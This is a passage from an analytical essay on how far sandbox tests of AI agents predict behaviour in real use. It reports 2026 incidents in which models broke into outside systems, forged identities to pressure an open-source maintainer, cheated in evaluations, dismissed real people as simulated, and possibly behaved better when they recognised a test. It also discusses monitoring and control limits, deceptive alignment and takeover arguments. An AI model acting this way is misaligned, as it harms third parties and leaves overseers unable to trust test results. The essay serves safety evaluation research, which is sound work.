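| People whose data the laboratory uses | Users whose images OpenAI removed from hosting sites | Nothing | Almost nothing | Privacy |

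Only the first four rows describe people who help build, run or protect the test. The others belong to the development context because the test can harm them, and they have no say in whether it goes ahead. Hugging Face was heard afterwards, but a wiki administrator has much less leverage. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

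Leaving these people out can also lead to the wrong protections. Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic and its customers, but the machines could still reach everyone else. An analyst who listed only the developer might have found nothing wrong with this.

Outsiders can also provide evidence. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. A laboratory could give outsiders an address for reporting suspicious activity and have its testers check these reports against the runs in progress. This would not have helped the two organisations that never detected Anthropic's models, so it can only supplement the laboratory's own monitoring.

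### Would better isolation be enough?

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues that a security engineer would see the OpenAI case as an operational failure rather than a finding about AI capability. OpenAI isolated its agents but let all of them reach a shared component with network access, which is a classic design error. Engineers have had trouble with sandboxes for over 30 years. When they build modern ones, such as those in web browsers, they assume that someone will eventually break in and add further defences to limit the damage. On this view, a laboratory that followed ordinary security practice could again assume that its tests concern nobody else.

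Statements from both companies support this. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it has rebuilt its training environment. Anthropic judged its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. Its models used an open connection and basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have been enough to prevent the attacks.

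But both have also given evidence against it. OpenAI at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Training may have encouraged this, because agents sometimes earned rewards after using unintended methods. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It had also set its strongest models to attack its improved containment, and they found new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

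Anthropic's evidence is also mixed. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the company it was attacking as real but carried on. Mythos 5 concluded that publishing the malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the view that the internet was fake, partly because the date was 2026. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this cautiously encouraging, though it is a single run. By September, Anthropic was calling the incidents "serious" and citing "biased reasoning", while denying that they represented a new kind of misalignment. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos 5's recklessness concerned Anthropic most.

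Horatau is probably right that better engineering would have prevented most of this harm, and more cheaply than better-behaved models would. But outsiders still belong in the analysis, because operations sometimes fail. A leak at a chemical plant is usually an operational failure too, and the plant's risk assessment still includes the neighbours. The people a sandbox failure could harm are also harder to identify, since they include anyone with a computer on the internet.

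Isolation does not help when a task needs the real internet. Testing how well an agent does research online, for example, requires letting it open web pages. Anthropic wants a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from both settings in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around a restriction on data. The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal impact. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic had to notify each agency and brief the White House.

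## How well does behaviour in a sandbox predict behaviour in full operation?

A laboratory can protect outsiders by testing its agent on copies of websites, servers and code, with no access to the real ones. But the bank will run the agent in a fully functional setting, one with the tools, permissions, data and targets of real use, and wants to know how it will behave there. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, warns that measurements from a controlled environment "may differ from risks that emerge in operational, real-world settings". Measuring early in a system's life may also give different results from measuring later, since some risks are latent at first and grow as the system adapts. The chapter does not say how large the difference between sandbox and operation is, or whether the sandbox makes a system look safer or more dangerous than it will be,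 both of which depend on what the sandbox leaves out.

### Differences of degree and differences in kind

Many of the differences between a sandbox and full operation are differences of degree. In the sandbox, the agent may have five tools instead of twenty, or work for an hour instead of a week. Testers can vary these quantities and look for a trend. If the agent makes mistakes in 1% of tasks with five tools and 2% with ten, the laboratory has reason to expect a higher rate with twenty, and can test that too.

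Even if a sandbox differs from full operation only in degree, the difference can cause problems when developers don't have time to remove it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, and that long tasks on a network were hard to test during such a short review. In Anthropic's later cybersecurity incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

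Other differences remain however long the test lasts. One is that effects in operation can be irreversible. When the agent deletes a copied payment record, the testers restore the copy and try again, so an average error rate describes the result well. At the bank, one error may be enough. If the agent makes an irreversible error with probability $p$ in each task, its chance of completing $n$ tasks without one is

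$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.01% and 50,000 tasks a year, the chance of a year with no such error is under 1%. A 99.99% success rate looks excellent in a sandbox, but at the bank it makes at least one such error a year almost certain.

Full operation also differs in kind from a sandbox because the agent faces real opponents. A thief will look for hidden instructions that the testers didn't think of. If the agent resists 999 of 1,000 planted instructions, the testers report a failure rate of 0.1%, but a thief who finds the one that works can use it every time.

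The last difference comes from the agent itself, which may act differently if it infers from its surroundings that they are fake or that someone is assessing it. A bridge, by contrast, responds to a test load just as it responds to traffic of the same weight.

### From a test result to a claim about the bank

Singh and colleagues wrote their June 2026 sandbox framework to stop people from reading too much into test results. In one of their hypothetical examples, a robot passes many simulated trials, then makes unsafe contact with a real object because the simulator modelled its gripper and clock as ideal.

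The eight parts of their sandbox definition, from the system under test to the residual risk, establish what happened in an experiment. To get from there to a claim about operation takes assumptions, which they call $\Lambda$. In slightly simplified notation, the inference is

$$(S, U, C, M, A, Q) \;\rightarrow\; (D \mid \Lambda).$$

Here $S$ is the sandbox, $U$ is the system, and $M$ is the monitoring. $C$ now covers only the scenarios the testers ran, not everything they could have varied. $A$ is the preserved record, $Q$ is the uncertainty, and $D$ is the claim about deployment.

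Suppose the laboratory's agent deletes no tests in 2,000 sandbox tasks, and the laboratory tells the bank that the agent will not delete tests in the bank's payment software. This claim depends on six kinds of assumption.

| Assumption | What it means here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The copied code behaves like the bank's | The copy runs its tests in seconds, while the bank's take an hour and often time out |
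| Coverage | The 2,000 tasks include the kinds the bank will set | The agent could pass every test, so it had no reason to delete one |
| Observability | The monitors would notice a deletion | The agent rewrites a test so that it always passes, and the monitors count only deletions |
| Containment | The boundary limits harm during the test | A forgotten download server connects the machine to the internet |
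| Transfer | What held in the sandbox also holds at the bank | The testers gave the agent unlimited time, and the bank sets it deadlines |
| Governance | The right people review the record and know its limits | The bank's managers receive a one-page summary |

Singh and colleagues then apply a weakest-link rule. They assess the evidence on fifteen dimensions, such as the realism of the network or of the timing, and a deployment claim can be no better supported than the weakest dimension it needs. If $N(D)$ is the set of dimensions necessary for claim $D$, and $e_i$ is the strength of the evidence on dimension $i$, the rule amounts to

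$$\text{support}(D) \;\le\; \min_{i \in N(D)} e_i.$$

Strong evidence on one point therefore can't make up for missing evidence on another. Suppose the laboratory answers the bank's doubts by running 20,000 tasks instead of 2,000, again with no deletions. If an event does not occur in $n$ independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/n$. The larger test lowers that limit from 0.15% to 0.015%, or from 75 deletions to 7.5 in a year of 50,000 changes. But if the bank's tasks include tests the agent can't pass and the laboratory's did not, neither figure applies to the bank, and it would learn more from 20 tasks with such tests than from the extra 18,000.

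The rule is useful, but someone has to decide which dimensions are necessary, and a company eager to sell its agent could leave out the weakest one. When a dimension is weak, the best response is often to make a more modest claim. Singh and colleagues cite SIMPLER, a robotics project that runs the same control programs in paired real and simulated tasks to check whether their performance ranks in the same order in both. The laboratory might similarly be able to show that version 2 of its agent deletes fewer tests than version 1, without knowing how many either would delete at the bank.

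### The same weights in a different configuration

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's product and in settings that did not reflect its production environment, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The company later found that the product's setup greatly reduces this kind of behaviour.

In this case the system behaved worse in the sandbox than in the version customers use, so the sandbox result is not a reliable forecast for the bank. Nor does a large reduction in attacks show that the system is safe, because the remaining rate also depends on the starting rate. If a model attacked infrastructure in 1 of every 50 test runs and the product's safeguards made attacks fifty times rarer, the rate would still be 1 in 2,500. A company whose agents carried out a million comparable tasks a day would see 400 attacks each day.

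The reduction also depends on the configuration. The bank might lose much of the benefit if it replaced the product's instructions with its own, or switched off the automatic review because it slowed the programmers down. Staff at the laboratory could lose it too if they used the same weights with fewer safeguards. A test report should therefore specify the configuration as exactly as the model.

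### Mythos 5 and the maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had seven models attempt a hacking challenge in 122 runs. The two networks they worked on were simulated, but the agents had access to the real internet so that they could download tools. AISI had isolated them from its other systems and switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks.

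AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) places in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

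AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

How well the incident predicts behaviour in operation depends on why Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer. The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked only because it thought they were fake, the incident might be a poor guide to how an agent would behave at a bank, where the customers are plainly real.

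Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Because the model can handle only so much text at once, the software periodically replaces its history with a summary during a long task. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They let Mythos 5 continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to its actions, so nobody was at risk. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the rules.

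After an average of about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. With a further section saying "do not attack", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This result is worrying because the model's answers changed while its conduct stayed the same. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. A laboratory that assessed its agent by interviewing it would have been reassured. The size of the gap between answers and conduct depended on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

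An important limit of the experiment is that although Järviniemi and colleagues changed what the model was told, the replay was still a simulation, and a model might have noticed. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. Anthropic ran similar experiments on a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious package. There too, clearer evidence that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, but unambiguous evidence made it stop. The truth therefore affected what Mythos 5 did in at least some cases, but the model needed far more evidence than a careful person would.

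Part of the trouble seems to be that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of plainly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer must be a machine because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results from its own incident, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. A quiz about whether an environment is real may therefore overestimate how well a model will judge the same evidence when it has a task to finish.

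### What a simulated rate can predict

To see how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic built its own version, in which the only solution broke the rules, and ran each model on it 150 times. It also gave the models coding tasks they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Four models were in all three tests.

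| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful act in a hacking challenge | Anthropic: tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

The first two tests resemble each other, yet Opus 5 scored 1% in one and 31% in the other. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity or deceiving a person. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably inflated, because the AI model that plays the environment tries to provoke bad behaviour. A rate measured in a sandbox depends on the sandbox as well as the model, so nobody should quote it as the rate to expect in operation.

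The models' ranking varies less than their absolute rates. Mythos 5 was the worst of the four in every column, and Opus 4.8 was the second worst. This supports the idea that comparisons between models carry over to new settings better than absolute rates do, but this evidence only compares simulations with each other. Anthropic also has reservations about how precisely its tests rank the models.

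A further step separates all these figures from operation. The tests put a model in a tempting situation every time, while in ordinary work such situations may be rare. Roughly,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation}).$$

The sandbox measures only the last term. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in its tests, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in deployment. Suppose the laboratory finds that its agent does something harmful in 30% of impossible tasks. Someone at the bank still has to count how many of the bank's tasks are impossible as written. If the count is 1 in 10,000 and the agent does 50,000 tasks a year, it will meet about five impossible tasks, and the bank should expect one or two harmful acts a year.

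A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the AISI scenarios, but it said it stopped mainly because it had met or expected practical obstacles. Opus 5 scored slightly worse, at 1%, but it usually stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful. That reason would still apply if the attack became easier, while GPT-5.5's might not. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, went ahead in 7% and 32% of samples.

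Tests have been better at predicting what models can do than what they will do. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes for the research group Epoch AI that benchmarks and expert assessments had led the group to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack of this kind. By contrast, Anthropic's pre-release tests did not warn it of misalignment as severe as that in its own incidents. In the sandbox framework, this was a failure of coverage, because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules.

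Earlier evaluations also gave some hints about conduct. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This was four days before the unsanctioned actions in its own test began. A model that cheats in a sandbox does not necessarily attack strangers, but testers who see it break small rules have reason to check what else it can reach.

### When the system recognises a test

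If a system in a sandbox concludes that its surroundings are fake, it may do things it would avoid in full operation, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If it instead concludes that someone is judging its conduct, it may behave unusually well and look safer than it is.

Anthropic's hacking scenario gives evidence of the first effect. In every run where a model took harmful action, its reasoning treated something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 appeared to regard the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, its reasoning treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. In the AISI scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

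Such results matter even if the model knew nobody would be hurt, because a model can draw the same conclusion when it is wrong, as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer. Anthropic suggests that because much of a model's training takes place in simulations, it may lean towards believing that it is in another one when it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, it excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the websites or applications were fake, and it was right about the websites.

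The bank's agent might also mistake live operation for a test. Suppose one of the bank's live servers is called "payments-test-02" because nobody renamed it when it went into service. An agent that is careless with test data could then be careless with real accounts. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its environment is simulated.

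The second effect is harder to deal with. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of the AISI scenarios, but it identified that purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models suspected such a test far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models are better aligned or better at spotting the test. Either would lower the attack rate in the sandbox, but only better alignment would certainly lower it at the bank.

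Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The experiment covered only one model and tested what it said rather than what it did, so it is limited evidence of how models behave in general. Still, it suggests that testers should vary whether the system thinks it is being observed.

Testers could also make their sandboxes more convincing, but agents can still learn a lot about where they are. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide the surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testing with real people and the real internet is the most realistic option, but a failed test there can hurt someone.

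### Is there a second try?

These difficulties would matter less if developers could correct their predictions after release. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that AI control should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling, with tests before deployment in a supporting role. That approach works as long as people survive the early failures and can still change the system.

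*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers can build and check their alignment methods only while systems are too weak to overpower people, but the methods have to work once systems are strong enough to do so. People can switch off and retrain a weaker system when it misbehaves, whereas a misaligned system that could overpower them could prevent this. Yudkowsky had earlier written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure at that point would kill everyone.

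Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot bring back for repair if something fails in space. AI combines all the differences in kind between a sandbox and full operation: failure is irreversible, the opponent is the system itself, and the system may be able to tell whether its chance to take control is real. A sandbox can imitate that chance, but a system strong enough to use a real one might recognise the imitation, and a weaker system could not take control even if the chance were real.

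Elementary probability shows how serious the problem could be. Let $A$ mean that a system is aligned, and $B$ that it is misaligned but will behave well until it can win. After it passes a test, the odds are

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{pass})}{P(A \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid B)}{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}.$$

If both kinds of system always pass, the last fraction is 1 and the developers learn nothing from the test, however many times they repeat it.

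In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before it. He argues that researchers can study smaller versions of the problem, find out which methods fail, and improve them, as they do in other sciences. He also expects that weaker systems could advance alignment research before anyone builds the most dangerous ones.

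The equation allows for this reply. A weak system may be bad at hiding its intentions, and tests are informative as long as misaligned systems sometimes fail them. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is of type $B$, and that such a system would fail 20% of tests, while an aligned one would always pass. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is of type $B$ falls to about 1.2%.

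How much this helps with a stronger system depends partly on how quickly capability increases. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled within a single year, so that people would live with very capable systems for some time before the most powerful arrived. Others who favour gradual release similarly argue that if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, people should be able to learn a good deal about the next one from experience with the current one. If capability jumps, the last system that people could study safely may be a poor guide to the next, which would be too capable to study safely.

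The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic made the kind of progress from trial and error that Christiano describes, using a system that was in no position to overpower humanity. It took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of training and trained it further with more exercises that reward respect for boundaries, such as admitting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average severity of biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released.

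But Anthropic measured that improvement in simulated scenarios, and its newer models are better at recognising tests. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the results would look the same if training were teaching models to pass tests. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably fix the failures in its incidents, but it calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful future models an unsolved problem.

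Christiano is right that we can gather evidence before the critical try, even if we get only one. Space agencies have learned a great deal from probes they lost, because their engineers were still there afterwards to study the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that this won't be true after a failed critical try with AI. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how closely the last correctable system will resemble the first uncorrectable one, and whether anyone will notice the change in time.

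### What would tell between the two views

Developers could make the disagreement more concrete by publishing predictions. Before each release, a laboratory would use its sandbox tests to forecast how often particular kinds of misconduct would occur in the first three months of live use, then compare the forecast with what happened. Forecasts that stayed accurate through several large increases in capability would favour Christiano's view. Growing errors would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's, especially if systems behaved well until they gained some new ability and then used it against their operators' wishes.

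Researchers could test the reasons for good behaviour more directly. They could remove the practical obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5 and see whether it began to attack. They could also make a test harder to recognise and see whether a newer model still behaved well. If it did, better alignment would become the more likely explanation.

Examining a model's internal state might eventually provide evidence that does not depend on the model mistaking a sandbox for full operation. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 but found only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state. A method that reliably detected such differences would help distinguish an aligned system from one waiting until full operation to misbehave, even if both behaved perfectly in the sandbox. Researchers would first have to show that the method worked on models deliberately trained to hide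 something, and then that it still worked as models became more capable.

Failed forecasts would be more informative than accurate ones. A few confident forecasts that went badly wrong on systems people could still correct would be a strong reason not to build stronger systems. A long run of accurate forecasts would justify more confidence in the next small step, but that record would cover only systems people could still switch off.

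## When can the two contexts be merged in one analysis?

An analyst who compares a sandbox forecast with what happens at the bank needs two sets of records, two lists of hazards and someone to keep them consistent. This is a lot of work for a small company, and some of it may be unnecessary. For example, a streaming service that updates its recommendations after every click has no obvious point when development stops, so its analyst might reasonably want to merge the two contexts into one, with a single set of actors, hazards and evidence. Whether that is safe depends on what the analyst merges.

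### Actors, stages and evidence

An analyst can merge the actors if one party both develops and operates the system. Merging the stages makes sense if training never stops, because no date then separates building the system from using it. Merging the evidence means pooling results from tests and live use into one figure. Each merge can be justified when the other two are not. For example, if a company develops and operates its own system, an analyst may still need to treat the stages and the evidence separately.

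When the laboratory's engineers use a frozen version of the agent, the laboratory is both developer and operator, but the two stages stay separate because the weights don't change while the engineers work. The evidence also stays separate if the sandbox tests ran on copied code with no internet connection and the engineers' version can reach the company's servers.

Cursor's Tab model learns from programmers' responses throughout the day, so its development and operation stages merge, but the people involved in each remain separate. Cursor decides what to train and release, while its customers' programmers work with the suggestions. Pooling the evidence is also difficult. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that Cursor's training method needs data from the current version, so earlier responses are out of date once the weights change. A risk analyst has a similar problem,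 because an error rate measured on Monday describes a version that is no longer in use on Tuesday.

Evidence from the two contexts can also be merged when other parts of them can't. Suppose a manufacturer tests a tumour-detection program with fixed weights on all the chest scans a hospital took last year, and the hospital then uses the program with the same scanners this year. If the two miss rates agree and doctors confirmed the diagnoses in the same way, pooling the results gives a better estimate of how often the program misses a tumour. But the manufacturer and the hospital are still separate parties, and training ended long ago.

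Each of these cases supports only one of the three merges, so no merge implies another. Even two together don't guarantee the third. Lyft developed and ran a system that matched drivers with passengers and, from 2021, learned from each match. According to Behdin and colleagues, every match moved a driver and so changed which matches were possible later. Records from the old matching rule therefore described cities with drivers in different places than under the new system. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company ran extensive experiments before the global launch.

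### What pooling does to the numbers

Suppose the laboratory's agent does something harmful in 1 of 100,000 sandbox runs and in 5 of its first 1,000 live runs at the bank. An analyst who pools the results gets

$$\frac{1+5}{100{,}000+1{,}000} \approx 0.006\%.$$

The live rate is 0.5%, so the pooled figure understates it by a factor of about 84.

This happens because the pooled rate is a weighted average. If $n_s$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of sandbox and live runs, and $r_s$ and $r_l$ are the rates of harm, then

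$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{n_s r_s + n_l r_l}{n_s + n_l}.$$

Live runs are the ones the bank cares about, but they get less than 1% of the weight because they make up less than 1% of the total. The laboratory could lower the pooled rate just by testing more. Another 900,000 sandbox runs, with nine more harmful outcomes, would bring it down to 0.0015% without any change at the bank.

Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, even with only five harmful outcomes. If the agent were equally dangerous in both settings, the probability of at least five of the six harmful outcomes occurring in the live runs would be less than one in a billion. A 95% confidence interval for the live rate is about 0.16% to 1.2%, and even the lower end is 27 times the pooled rate.

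An analyst should do a check like this before pooling, but passing it is not enough. If the bank had seen no harmful outcomes in 1,000 runs, the live rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 300 times the sandbox rate. Pooling can also exaggerate the danger, for example when testers have switched off the product's safeguards.

Even equal rates in the sandbox and in live use would not make the risks equal. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often something starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence occurs, and the size of the resulting harm. In a sandbox, testers may start the sequence deliberately, and they can usually repair the damage by restoring a copy. Suppose each harmful outcome costs the bank $20,000 and the agent does 50,000 tasks a year. The estimated annual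 loss is $5 million using the live rate but only about $59,000 using the pooled rate.

The sandbox runs are still useful for finding rare kinds of failure, because the one harmful run may have involved something the bank has not yet encountered. The analyst can add that failure to the list of hazards and still take the overall rate from live use.

### The low-stakes argument

If live use is the best guide to live risk, a company could rely on it more and continually retrain the system on whatever goes wrong. Behdin and colleagues recommend this for systems that still receive a measurable reward after release and work in surroundings too complex to learn in advance. They argue mostly from performance, citing Lyft's system, which brought in over $30 million in additional revenue a year.

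Christiano gave a safety argument for continual retraining in *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021). It applies to situations where no handful of decisions matters much, and the system's average behaviour matters only over periods far longer than its developers need to gather new data and retrain it. Suppose a music service's recommender plays Christmas songs to everyone in January. It performs badly for a day, then retraining corrects it, and the only harm is some skipped songs. The developers didn't have to anticipate the problem, which is a big advantage because sandbox tests often fail to predict live behaviour when the testers did not think of some situation.

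The formal version uses $U_t(y)$, the expected utility if the system produces output $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make to this utility. Let $k$ be the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than the order of

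$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Here $\rho k$ is the most damage the system can do before retraining. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only if $\rho k$ is small compared with the total value at stake.

The $\sqrt{T}$ comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that make a series of decisions and learn from each result. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines a learner's regret as its total loss minus the total loss of the best single decision it could have made every time:

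$$\text{regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{x \in K} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

In this formula $x_t$ is the decision in round $t$, $K$ is the set of allowed decisions, and $f_t(x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ in that round. The definition of regret uses the worst possible sequence of losses. One simple method, online gradient descent, adjusts the decision slightly after each round in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It guarantees that

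$$\text{regret}_T \le \tfrac{3}{2}\, G D \sqrt{T}.$$

$D$ is the largest distance between any two allowed decisions, and $G$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the decision changes. In a single round, the loss from one decision can therefore exceed the loss from another by at most $GD$.

If $GD$ is 1, total regret is at most 150 over 10,000 rounds and 1,500 over a million, so the limit on average regret per round falls from 0.015 to 0.0015. With enough rounds, the learner does almost as well on average as the best fixed decision, even if an opponent chooses the losses.

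The proof requires the losses to be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, so that small steps downhill lead to the bottom. The losses used to train neural networks are not convex, so Christiano can't prove the bound for them, but he expects something similar to hold. Where it does, an analyst has good reason to treat training and operation as one process with one average error rate, because the system corrects its mistakes as it works.

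### Losses that retraining cannot repair

A guarantee about averages helps little if one decision can do more harm than all the others. Suppose an ordinary mistake by the bank's agent causes a loss of 1 unit and the worst possible mistake causes a loss of a million. Then $GD$ must be at least a million, and the guaranteed average regret doesn't fall to 1 unit per task until the agent has done about 2.25 trillion tasks. At 50,000 tasks a year, that would take 45 million years. Hazan requires losses to be bounded for a related reason. Otherwise an opponent could keep making later losses smaller, and the learner would never recover from the first one.

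Some mistakes also limit what every later decision can achieve. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give a very simple example. Any learner must choose some action $y$ in the first round with a probability $p$ greater than zero. Suppose the first round costs nothing, and the loss in each later round is

$$f_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first action was } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

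Nothing the learner does after the first round affects its loss. Ordinary regret is zero because it takes the past as given and compares only the current choice with its alternatives. But the learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, which grows linearly with $T$, and a different first action would have avoided all of it.

If the agent's first action at the bank were to delete the only record of who owes money to whom, even a perfect replacement could do no better than the agent from then on. The agent's ordinary regret would stay at zero while the bank went out of business.

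Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by following a different course from the start. They prove that no method can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than $T$. Such a guarantee is possible if each action stops affecting losses after a fixed number of rounds, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still relies on a similar assumption.

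In Christiano's definition, $U_t$ includes all the later effects of a decision, so the deleted record makes $\rho$ enormous instead of producing the misleading zero. If the agent makes 1,000 decisions before it can learn from them and none can cost more than $5, it can do at most $5,000 of damage before retraining. If a single decision can cost $10 million, the limit is $10 billion, and the bound is useless to the bank.

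Reinforcement learning has a similar example, known as "Heaven or Hell". *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes a learner that starts with two actions, each leading to a state it can never leave. One state, Heaven, gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other, Hell, gives nothing, and the learner cannot tell in advance which action leads where. If it chooses the first action with probability $q$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-q)T$ when that action leads to Heaven and $qT$ when it leads to Hell. One of these is always at least $T/2$, so no learning method can guarantee that the average regret per step will fall.

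Theorists usually assume such problems away. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) assumes that a learner can always recover from a single wrong action. It measures how long recovery can take by the problem's diameter,

$$\max_{s,s'} \min_{\pi} N_\pi(s,s'),$$

where $N_\pi(s,s')$ is the expected number of steps from state $s$ to state $s'$ under strategy $\pi$. If the bank has a backup, its agent can return from "record deleted" to "record intact" in a few steps. Without one, the diameter is infinite.

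*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) obtains a guarantee without this assumption. Its learner can ask a mentor what to do in an unfamiliar situation, as an AI surgeon might ask the doctor supervising it. Over time, the learner's average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of questions both approach zero. The method works only if the learner can recognise unfamiliar situations and if similar situations call for similar actions.

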